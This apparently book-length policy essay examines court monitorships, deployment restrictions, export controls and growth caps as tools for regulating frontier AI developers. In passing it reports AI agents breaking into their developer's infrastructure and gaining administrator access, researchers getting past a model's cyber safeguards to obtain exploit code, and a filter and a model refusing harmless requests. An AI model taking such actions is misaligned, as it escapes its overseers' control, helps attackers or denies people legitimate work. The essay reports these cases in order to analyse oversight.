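Apple objected almost at once that Bromwich charged $1,100 an hour, that his first two weeks had cost $138,432, and that he wanted to interview senior executives and directors with no connection to e-books. Cote refused to remove him. An appeals court also left him in place, but stressed that his job was to check whether Apple had suitable policies and taught them to the right people, not to search for other wrongdoing.

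In October 2015 the Justice Department recommended letting Apple's monitorship end on schedule. It thought the company's compliance program had improved a great deal, but complained that Apple had never fully accepted the monitor. The monitor's fees were trivial for Apple, so the dispute over them was probably about control. A frontier developer's lawyers would raise similar objections, and a decree can prevent some of them by fixing the budget, the subjects the monitor may investigate and the time the company has to answer a request.

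### Do monitors prevent repeat offenses?

There is little good evidence on whether monitors improve companies' behavior. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office found that the Justice Department had no measures to show whether its agreements with companies improved their behavior. In 2021 Lisa Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, said that between 10 and 20 percent of major corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the department before. That figure does not separate companies that had monitors from those that did not. Even if it did, the comparison could mislead, because prosecutors are more likely to require a monitor when they distrust the company.

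Federal law lets the US Justice Department sue police forces that routinely violate people's rights, and many of these cases end in a consent decree with a monitor. In 2020 the criminologist Li Sian Goh found that agreements with a court-appointed monitor were associated with about 29 percent fewer killings by police, while federal intervention without one made no clear difference.

The result for police departments supports having an AI developer's monitor report to a judge, because a department that ignored its monitor had to explain itself in court. But a police department isn't much like a company racing its competitors, and the Justice Department did not choose its targets at random.

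### Designing a monitorship for a frontier developer

Suppose the hypothetical developer agrees to a decree after its second breach. The government could suggest three candidates for monitor, the developer could reject one, and the judge could choose between the other two. The developer should pay the monitor through an account that the court controls, so that it cannot pressure the monitor by delaying payment. A team of 20 people at $600,000 each would cost $12 million a year, or about five hours of the developer's revenue.

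The monitor needs to run the model on the developer's systems, including versions without the usual safeguards, since dangerous behavior may appear only in those versions. OpenAI removes some protections when it tests and trains its models, as the California Attorney General points out in the November complaint. The monitor seldom needs its own copy of the model's weights, and each extra copy increases the risk of theft.

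Logs need protection from the developer's own agents, as under a license condition. The same complaint describes OpenAI's agents breaking into the company's infrastructure and gaining administrator-level access to critical systems. The developer should therefore send training and agent logs, as it creates them, to storage that only the monitor controls. The monitor should also be able to interview engineers without a company lawyer or manager present, provided the decree forbids retaliation.

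Security clearances cause a problem that none of the three precedents had. Tests of whether a model can help someone build nuclear weapons may involve classified information, and a clearance can take months. Many AI researchers in the United States are not citizens and generally cannot get one. The monitor could assign the classified tests to a few cleared team members and let everyone else work on the rest. But the executive branch decides who gets a clearance, and judges have been reluctant to second-guess those decisions since a 1988 Supreme Court ruling. A president who disliked a monitor could keep that person away from the most important tests without asking the court to remove the monitor.

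Publishing a monitor's reports lets customers and rival developers learn from them, but engineers speak more freely in private, and a detailed report on a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. When a customer asked to see the monitor's report on the bank HSBC, a federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that it could stay secret because it was not a court document. An AI decree should specify at the start what will be published. A reasonable rule would give the full report to the judge and the government and require a public summary within 30 days, with the number of breaches and whether the developer fixed them.

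A fixed 20-year term like Facebook's makes little sense for an AI developer, because it would probably outlast the products, the management and most of the technical terms in the order. The Microsoft decree had a shorter fixed term that the court could extend, so the company could not just wait for it to expire. For the hypothetical developer, the monitorship could end after two years and three consecutive releases without a serious breach. Only models trained above a set amount of computing power would count, so the company could not satisfy the rule by releasing three small ones.

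### Are there enough qualified people?

Few people are experts in frontier AI, and many of them have worked for the companies a court would ask them to inspect. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded a research center whose evaluation team became METR, then led safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and in September joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, also came from OpenAI. These careers are evidence of competence, and probably of independence in some cases, but a judge who excluded everyone with such a history would have few people to choose from.

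A monitor's shares in AI developers are a more serious conflict of interest than past employment. A former employee who still owns shares in the developer gains from a favorable report, and one who owns shares in a competitor gains from an unfavorable one. An AI decree could copy the rules for the Microsoft technical committee, whose members could not have worked for Microsoft or a competitor in the year before their appointment, or work for either for two years after their term. It could also require members to sell their shares in every frontier developer.

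Most of a monitor's work does not require someone who has trained a frontier model. Security auditors can check who had access to a server, and former nuclear inspectors or bank examiners know how to interview nervous staff and follow up a vague answer. Perhaps five people on a team of 20 would need deep knowledge of how such models behave. A court could find five such people, but it would struggle if five developers needed monitors at once. It would also have to compete with the salaries developers pay and with governments that want the same people. Congress could ease the shortage by paying for a standing pool of inspectors that courts can draw on, although training them would take years.

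### Florida's motion

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI and Sam Altman. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed the suit in June 2026, after prosecutors had reviewed ChatGPT conversations with the man accused of a fatal shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

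On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction. It would bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without "independent third-party guardrails and approval", according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). Among other things, it would stop the company from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida and from calling it safe and accurate.

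The first request would create something close to a development license without a licensing law. WLRN's list of the requests does not identify the third party or give a standard for approval, and "any" model would include small and harmless ones. The order's reach is also doubtful, because the state law that Uthmeier relies on provides for injunctions "effective throughout the state" (Tom's Hardware, *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*), and OpenAI does much of its work elsewhere. A court can sometimes order a defendant to change what it does in another state, but Florida would have to persuade the judge that this law allows it.

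Uthmeier's strongest material came from OpenAI. The motion quotes Christiano's warning of "a meaningful risk" of losing control of AI and Altman's statement to the UN Security Council about when companies should not train models. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models three days earlier. Uthmeier said Altman could join the request if he meant what he had said about slowing down, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*. If Altman had joined, the result would effectively have been a consent decree.

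OpenAI replied that it would resume training only when it had further safeguards and that it wanted rules for the whole industry. The company's reluctance is understandable, because a decree would bind it alone. But if a director's candid warning is quoted against his company, other directors may write less, and a monitor depends on written records.

The judge had not ruled when FOX 13 published *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*, and there seem to be no reports of a ruling as of early December.

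### Eight more states, and California

On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They allege that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that endangered children and other vulnerable users (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). OpenAI said it had introduced protections for younger users and would keep improving them (Mint, *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, 2026).

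Most of what the states want concerns the chatbot, and a court could write much of it into a precise order. The exception is a request to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. No test can show such alignment today, so a judge would find it nearly impossible to decide whether the company had disobeyed. A useful version would name a specific action. For example, it could bar any AI agent from changing the code that trains its successor until a named employee has approved the change and the monitor has a record of it.

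Eight separate suits could produce eight different orders, a problem states have avoided before. In 1998, 46 of them settled with the big tobacco companies on common terms, and courts in each state entered matching decrees. A joint settlement with OpenAI could pay for one monitor for all the states. This would cost less than eight monitors and make it much harder for the company to exploit differences between them.

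California's suit of 16 November is the best suited to a decree with a monitor, because it concerns OpenAI's testing. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments, according to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026). He also wants the company to give up profits from the practices he challenges, the Associated Press reports.

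Bonta seeks a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. If the court counted only the 80 or so times that OpenAI admits it lost control of its agents, the maximum would be about $200,000, or five minutes of the hypothetical developer's revenue. If it counted misleading statements to customers, the total could be much larger. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson by counting its misleading communications one by one. Bonta's bargaining power depends heavily on which method the judge would accept.

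The attorney general's complaint also shows why a monitor would help. His office says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A monitor with its own access to the logs would not have to wait for the company's lawyers to decide what to hand over.

Advocacy groups have tried to address OpenAI's objection that it is being singled out. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits ask a San Francisco court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies together. An order covering all five would remove the competitive disadvantage of obeying it. But private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property, which the attorney general does not have to do. The California Supreme Court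 ruled in 2023 that an organization can meet this requirement if it had to spend resources responding to the challenged practice, so the groups have an argument, though the companies will certainly contest it.

None of these suits appears to have produced a consent decree or a monitor by early December, and cases like these usually take years.

### Evaluators by invitation and the White House accord

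Anthropic and OpenAI have offered a voluntary substitute. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside AI developers, and he committed Anthropic to hosting them whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment.

Embedded evaluators could see more than an auditor who visits once a year, and they could start long before any court rules. But a developer could limit their access just before an important launch or decline to renew their contract, and they would have no judge to complain to. They may also withhold harsh judgments if their organization depends on the same few companies for access. A company serious about the pledge could offer it as a term of a settlement with one of the states suing it, with the evaluator's access and right to publish written into the order.

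The accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump at the White House on 29 September calls for a board committee at each company, in addition to the internal controls and outside auditors described earlier. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force, even with the deadlines the companies have since accepted. The companies will hire the auditors themselves, as Facebook hired PwC.

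A company that signs the accord and does nothing still takes some legal risk. If it tells customers or investors that an independent auditor has checked its safety controls when none has, the FTC or a state could sue it for deception. The FTC built its first case against Facebook on the company's own promises about privacy. A developer can avoid this risk by saying very little about the accord, so deception claims work best against companies that want credit for signing it.

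## Restricting who may use a model and for what

A government can restrict a model's deployment in an afternoon and lift the restriction once the developer has fixed the problem, while the states suing OpenAI may wait years for a consent decree. If the hypothetical developer's untested model proved good at breaking into computer networks, a restriction would directly limit who could use it and for what, whereas a fine would leave it on sale and a monitor would arrive too late.

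### The options from mild to severe

| Restriction | How the regulator checks compliance | How fast the developer can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Block certain uses | Sends test requests from ordinary accounts | Hours |
| Stronger filters | Hires testers to get past the filters and to count the harmless requests they block | Hours to loosen a setting, weeks to train a better filter |
| Vetted users only | Compares login records with the approved list | A day |
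| Limit on usage | Reads billing and data center records | Hours |
| No release of weights | Searches download sites and reviews security logs | A day, but nobody can reverse the release itself |
| No use in one country | Tries to connect from that country | Hours, though some customers will have left |
| No internal deployment | Reads access logs and interviews staff | Hours, though delayed projects take longer to recover |
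| Temporary suspension | Checks that the public service is off, and reads logs for hidden use | About a day, and longer on other companies' cloud services |

The order of severity can change with the model. Blocking one use is mild for a general chatbot but close to a ban for a model that people buy mainly for that use. A developer that relies on a model to write its own code might prefer a ban on selling the model to a ban on internal deployment. A ban on internal deployment is also the hardest restriction to check.

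Filters need the most careful testing. Many are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. If a classifier stops 99 percent of attempts at a certain attack, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Testers should therefore attack repeatedly, and the developer should have to close accounts that keep trying. Filters also block harmless requests by mistake. A filter that blocks 1 percent of them would refuse a million a day on a service that receives 100 million of them daily.

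A usage limit slows down someone who needs thousands of attempts but not someone who needs one good answer. Unlike a growth cap, it applies to a single model.

The EU can request restrictions like these under the AI Act, and the FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce order them in an emergency. In June 2026 the US government had no such law, so it used export controls.

### The directive of 12 June 2026

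On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with strong filters to stop it helping with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, the company's program for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

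After learning of the Amazon report, the government asked Anthropic to pause the release. An official told Curi that the failure of this request prompted the order. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the secretary of commerce, requiring a license to export or transfer Fable 5 or Mythos 5, or to give any foreign citizen access to either model. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, as well as its foreign employees elsewhere. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Lutnick also threatened criminal charges, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

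Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a license for certain exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

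The directive left American citizens free to use both models, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for all customers worldwide and kept its other models running. An identity check at login would not have solved the problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many people reach a model through another company's software, which sends requests automatically. An American firm with one Canadian engineer could have broken the rule without Anthropic knowing.

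A suspension like this can cost a developer nearly as much as the EU's maximum fine. If the hypothetical developer's flagship model earned half its revenue, about $27 million a day, losing it for 19 days would cost about $520 million, compared with a maximum fine of $600 million. The loss would be smaller if customers moved to the company's older models, as Anthropic's customers could.

### How the models came back

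Mythos 5 returned first, although it had fewer safeguards. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide it to the organizations listed in an annex, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that the company had promised to work with the government on standards and releases. The list was practical because Mythos had few users and the government could approve each one, whereas hundreds of millions of people could use Fable.

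The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable the next day. Lutnick cited an evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong people, but did not explain what had reduced that risk. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that outsiders did not know which changes had satisfied the department.

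Fable returned with a new classifier that, by Anthropic's figures, blocks the technique described in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious methods of bypassing those safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research.

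The extra caution inconvenienced users. Anthropic admitted that the new classifier flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some customers reported that Fable refused basic biology questions. A lawyer writing for the firm Steptoe, who had already seen it balk at patents on medicines, found it "even touchier than before". These reports are anecdotal, and Anthropic promised to reduce the errors. But the government would be blamed for an attack, while Anthropic would lose the annoyed customers, so the government had a strong reason to prefer an overcautious filter.

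### Was the directive justified?

Officials argued that Anthropic had left them no choice. They told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had used Fable to reach the full cyber abilities of Mythos, and that Anthropic had not taken their warnings seriously (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A senior official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us" (quoted by Bracy in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). If officials believed that any user could now attack a power company with Fable, waiting weeks for a formal process would have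 been reckless.

Anthropic disputed both the danger and the account of the calls. A person close to the company told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. In Anthropic's own tests, weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. Nearly 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the order, arguing that the models were not uniquely good at finding flaws and that defenders needed them.

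The Amazon report does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot settle the question. Anthropic had an interest in calling the problem minor, but it named the models it tested, so anyone with the report can repeat the comparison. The government has not identified anything Fable could do that the other models could not. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing center considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If they did, it is hard to explain why the department treated the problem as an emergency.

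The legal objections are stronger than the technical ones. According to Mayer Brown, treating access to a model over the internet as an export is new for the department. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department advised companies that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. A pending bill would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power. The military intelligence rule is also tied to particular countries, but the order covered all foreigners.

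Four House members from both parties sent Lutnick 12 questions on 18 June in a letter headed *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether he had followed the statute's consultation and public notice process, whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem, and what it had to do to get the order lifted. Kessler later told the House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one for the kind of letter used to impose the order.

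Secret letters are normal in export control, but they usually concern sales to particular foreign buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that they often come before a public rule. No public rule followed the letter to Anthropic. Other developers could not tell which abilities would trigger an order, or whether Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon had played a part. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of new models and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. In Axios's *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), critics said the directive amounted to licensing anyway.

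Customers had little recourse because export control law exempts most of the department's decisions from the usual rules for challenging an agency in court. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, claiming that the directive went beyond what the statute allows (The Next Web, 2026). The government withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the court little to decide.

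The directive did give the government more influence over other developers. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of approved partners after a government request (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary process. This effect fits Ayres and Braithwaite's theory, since a regulator that has used a severe power can get more from companies by asking. But they wanted companies to have plenty of warning and a fair chance to comply, whereas Anthropic had only hours.

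After the episode, Al Carns, a British member of parliament, complained that British hospitals had been testing the model when "a foreign government" switched it off. Others in Europe called for homegrown AI. If American restrictions regularly cut off allies, they will push those allies toward developers that American regulators cannot reach.

### Italy's order on ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, restricted OpenAI's chatbot by ordering the company to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante said that OpenAI did not tell people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, gave inaccurate information about people and did not check users' ages. OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done about these problems and risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide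 turnover.

OpenAI blocked Italian users within about a day. On 11 April the Garante published its conditions for lifting the order, most of them due by 30 April. OpenAI had to explain how it used data, establish a legal basis for training, let people object to it, offer a way to correct or delete false information, and ask users their age. Stricter age checks were not due until September. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after four weeks.

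The order worked well on matters that OpenAI could fix with a new web page or form, though the first age check mostly asked users to confirm that they were old enough, which any child could do. A restriction of a few weeks could not settle whether a company may train on data about millions of people who never agreed to it. The Garante continued its investigation and in December 2024 fined OpenAI €15 million, partly because it still considered the original training unlawful. OpenAI contested the fine.

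A developer can easily block a country, but this mainly stops people who don't care enough to evade it. Some Italians got around their country's block. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian software developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Interest in tools that hide a user's location rose at the same time.

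### Blocking Grok's image tools

At the end of 2025, users of the social network X began asking xAI's chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia and the Philippines followed within days.

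On 9 January the company limited image requests on X to paying subscribers. The British government criticized this for turning the abuse into a premium service. Five days later the company announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, and that it would block such images in countries where they were illegal. The Philippines and Malaysia restored access later in January. Indonesia did so on 1 February, on condition that it could block the service again if the abuse returned.

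All three governments had blocked Grok for an abuse that anyone could see, and they got new limits on it within three weeks. But they lifted their blocks largely on the company's assurances. When Reuters journalists tested Grok after the changes, it still produced sexualized pictures in most of their attempts, even when told that the person had not consented. The governments should have run such a test before restoring access, since a few people can do it in an afternoon.

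A Dutch court took a narrower approach in March, when it ordered xAI to stop generating sexual images of people without their consent in the Netherlands or pay €100,000 a day. The order leaves other uses of Grok unrestricted, but the fine is small for a company owned by one of the world's richest men.

### Exclusion from government purchasing

A government can also refuse to buy from a developer, and it needs no AI law to do so. The Defense Department used this power against Anthropic because it considered the company's limits on its models too strict. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Pete Hegseth, the defense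 secretary, announced that he would designate it a supply-chain risk to national security. Hegseth issued the formal decision on 3 March under two statutes.

The hypothetical developer could bear losing one customer. Anthropic's July 2025 contract with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, which is at most 1 percent of the hypothetical developer's yearly revenue. The label had a wider effect because it also reached the Pentagon's contractors, and Hegseth initially barred them from any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that contractors became cautious, while the public's use of Claude surged.

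Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the designation under the first statute was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against the company for its public statements. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) called the government's supporting record "slim". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, by two votes to one.

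The appeals court held that the second statute does not require bad intent, so it was enough that Claude might prove unreliable. The evidence, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had claimed a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought the second statute required bad intent too.

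The court's concern about reliability is reasonable, and a military may choose a supplier that imposes fewer limits, but the Pentagon could have done that by not renewing a contract. The court also relied on Anthropic's ability to influence Claude by training and updating it, which every developer can do with its own models. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that the ruling invites similar action against other contractors that fall out of favor. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 17 former national security officials argued that the Pentagon had announced its decision before finding reasons for it, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

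Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests rarely succeed, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant this one because it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018. The court does not seem to have decided by early December. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can remove Anthropic's products from its systems, and contractors may have to find, report and stop any use of them in their work for the department.

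The government could instead use purchasing to support safety rules. An agency could refuse to buy the hypothetical developer's new model until an outsider had run the missing tests and delivered the results. The exclusion should cover only the untested model and not apply to what contractors use in their own offices. After the Anthropic case, a developer could reasonably fear losing more government business by adding a safeguard than by skipping a test.

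### Drafting a restriction order

An order on the hypothetical developer's untested model might read as follows:

> The company released this model without the cyberattack tests that the license requires. From 9 a.m. on Monday it may offer the model only to business customers whose identity it has already verified. It may offer the model to everyone again once an approved tester has run the tests and the regulator has confirmed that the safeguards block the attacks the tester tried. The regulator must decide within ten working days of receiving the tester's report.

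The first sentence gives a reason that the company can contest and its competitors can learn from. Some details must stay secret because publishing a way around a filter would help attackers, but the regulator can put them in a confidential annex for the company and the court. Lutnick's letter, by contrast, left even Anthropic to guess at the reason.

The scope relies on records the company already has. Before the regulator signs any order, it should ask the developer's engineers how they would carry it out, which takes an hour even in an emergency. If the Commerce Department had asked Anthropic whether it could identify foreign users, it would have learned that its order would also cut off Americans. If the department wanted that result, it should have ordered it openly. The scope should also protect customers who can't switch quickly. A hospital could keep the model for 30 days for tasks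 unrelated to the danger, or the developer could send the hospital's requests to an older model, as Anthropic now does with blocked requests.

The condition for lifting the order is an event that outsiders can verify. Italy came closest with its published list. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines accepted assurances, and the June directive had no public condition, so Anthropic had to negotiate to get it lifted. A company in that position will promise almost anything, including things unrelated to the danger. The deadline prevents the regulator from keeping a model off the market by reading the report slowly.

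### Why published weights defeat a restriction

These restrictions all work because the developer runs the model on computers it controls or rents, where it can refuse a customer, add a filter or switch the model off. Once it publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. Users can remove the safeguards with a little further training, and the developer cannot see what they do. An order to block a use, check identities or leave a country would bind the developer but not the people holding copies.

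Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that American export controls have not covered models with published weights, because nobody can contain them after publication. Restricting Fable had limited value for the same reason. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that Anthropic said could reproduce the attack, comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company known for publishing its weights. The security experts who wrote to Lutnick said Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones.

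After a developer publishes a model's weights, a regulator can still ask download sites to remove the files, forbid cloud companies to sell access to the model and stop the developer from releasing a stronger version. These steps make the model less convenient to use, but a criminal group needs only one copy of the weights. A ban on releasing weights therefore has to come before publication. The regulator could require the developer to offer the model through its own service for six months first, while filters and suspensions still work, and allow publication only if nothing alarming has turned up. The ban also depends on how well the developer guards the weights, because theft would bypass the waiting period.

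## Capping a developer's growth

A growth cap, unlike a deployment restriction, lets a company continue its existing business. Regulators rarely use one. The best-known examples are the US Federal Reserve's 2018 limit on Wells Fargo and the Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 limit on Boeing's 737 MAX.

### How the Federal Reserve froze Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo paid $190 million in 2016 over its unauthorized accounts, but its controls remained weak. On 2 February 2018 the Federal Reserve (2018) announced that the bank could not grow beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its governance and controls. This capped its assets at $1.95 trillion, according to Oman Observer's *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over scandal* (2018). A bank's assets are mostly loans and securities, so a bank that cannot add assets has few ways to increase its income.

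Wells Fargo could still take deposits and make consumer loans, and it could drop one kind of business to make room for another. Lincoln Daily News' *Fed puts brakes on Wells Fargo* reports that the bank planned to shed deposits from financial institutions and some low-yielding trading assets so that its core lending could keep growing.

The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist Issued Upon Consent* (2018) applied the limit to the average of two consecutive quarters, so the bank could hold $1.97 trillion in one quarter if it had held $1.93 trillion in the one before. The order used a total that the bank already reported and that included its subsidiaries, which left little to argue about. To have the cap lifted, Wells Fargo had to complete four steps:

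1. Within 60 days, submit one plan for better oversight by its board and another for managing compliance and operational risk.
2. Get the Fed's written approval of both plans.
3. Carry out the plans and have an outside expert acceptable to the Fed review the result by 30 September 2018.
4. Get written confirmation that it had met all these conditions.

A second outside review would later check whether the improvements had lasted, but the cap did not depend on it. The Fed could add further limits if progress was too slow. Every director had to sign the order, and the bank agreed to replace four of them that year.

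### Seven years under the cap

Wells Fargo thought it could finish within eight months. *The Real Wells Fargo* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Financial Services Committee, found that the bank had asked for the September deadline. It sent its first plans on 3 April 2018, and the Fed's staff replied in May that they were too "materially incomplete" to evaluate. After two extensions, the bank submitted a new version on 31 October. The Fed rejected that version too, in March 2019, citing "illogical timeframes" among other faults, and warned that a third failure could bring further action.

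Internal emails suggest that the bank's leaders cared more about ending the cap than about fixing the defects behind it. Less than three weeks after the order, Elizabeth Duke, who chaired the board, wrote that the bank's credibility, and perhaps its viability, depended on getting out of its consent orders. Timothy Sloan, the chief executive, told directors that the bank could resubmit its plans on time but should ask for an extension, partly to persuade the Fed that lifting the cap was not the bank's "singular goal". In April 2019 Amanda Norton, the chief risk officer, warned colleagues of reports that employees were cutting corners because they lacked time and resources.

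Sloan had stepped down a few days earlier. His successor, Charles Scharf, took over late that year and made satisfying regulators his top priority, according to InvestmentNews' *Wells Fargo gets Fed nod for overhaul plan*. In 2021, three years after the order, Banking Dive cited a Bloomberg report that Fed officials had accepted the bank's plans. Carrying them out took another three years. The bank sent the Fed the outside review in September 2024, according to Reuters' *Wells Fargo sends Fed crucial review for lifting asset cap* (2024).

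The Federal Reserve's *Order Removing Growth Restriction in Cease and Desist Order Issued Upon Consent*, dated 30 May 2025, ended the cap but kept the rest of the 2018 order in force. The Fed announced the change on 3 June and ended the remaining requirements in March 2026, when it noted that the repairs had "spanned nearly a decade" (Federal Reserve, 2026).

The Fed loosened the cap once, in April 2020, when it let Wells Fargo exclude emergency pandemic loans to small businesses from the total on condition that the bank gave up what it earned from them. A cap on an AI developer would need a similar exception, for example for a model that hospitals or network defenders urgently required.

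When the cap began, Wells Fargo expected it to reduce 2018 profit by $300 million to $400 million, less than 2 percent of the previous year's profit. By the time it ended, the bank had missed out on about $39 billion by one measure, according to InvestmentNews' *Fed ends Wells Fargo's asset cap restriction, opening long-blocked path to growth*, which called the cap "the most-feared punishment in banking". That averages more than $5 billion a year, although any such estimate depends on a guess about how fast the bank would otherwise have grown. By comparison, the bank had paid federal authorities a little over $4 billion in fines and settlements during the first Trump administration, according to House Financial Services Committee Republicans' *Uniquely Flawed* (2020).

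### Did the cap change the bank?

Milder measures had failed. From 2013 to 2017 the Fed sent the bank private letters about its risk management, and the House Democratic staff concluded that relying on them had left the problem unresolved for five years. The agencies that penalized the bank in 2016 also ordered it to write better compliance plans. One of them, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, still had not approved the bank's plan in January 2020.

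The cap did not work quickly either. Wells Fargo had been under it for more than a year when Sloan resigned in March 2019, but the committee's Republicans found that the bank was no closer to complying with its orders than when he took over in 2016. The bank made progress under new managers, who also faced orders from two other regulators and hostile hearings in Congress, so the cap was only one source of pressure. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, credited focused management, a strong board and "strict supervision" in *Statement on Wells Fargo Asset Cap Termination by Governor Michael S. Barr* (2025).

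No comparable bank went through the same years without a cap, so nobody can separate these causes. The cap probably mattered because, unlike a fine, it kept Wells Fargo from growing until the bank satisfied the Fed. At first this incentive produced hurried paperwork, and it did some good only when people who knew how to run a compliance program were in charge.

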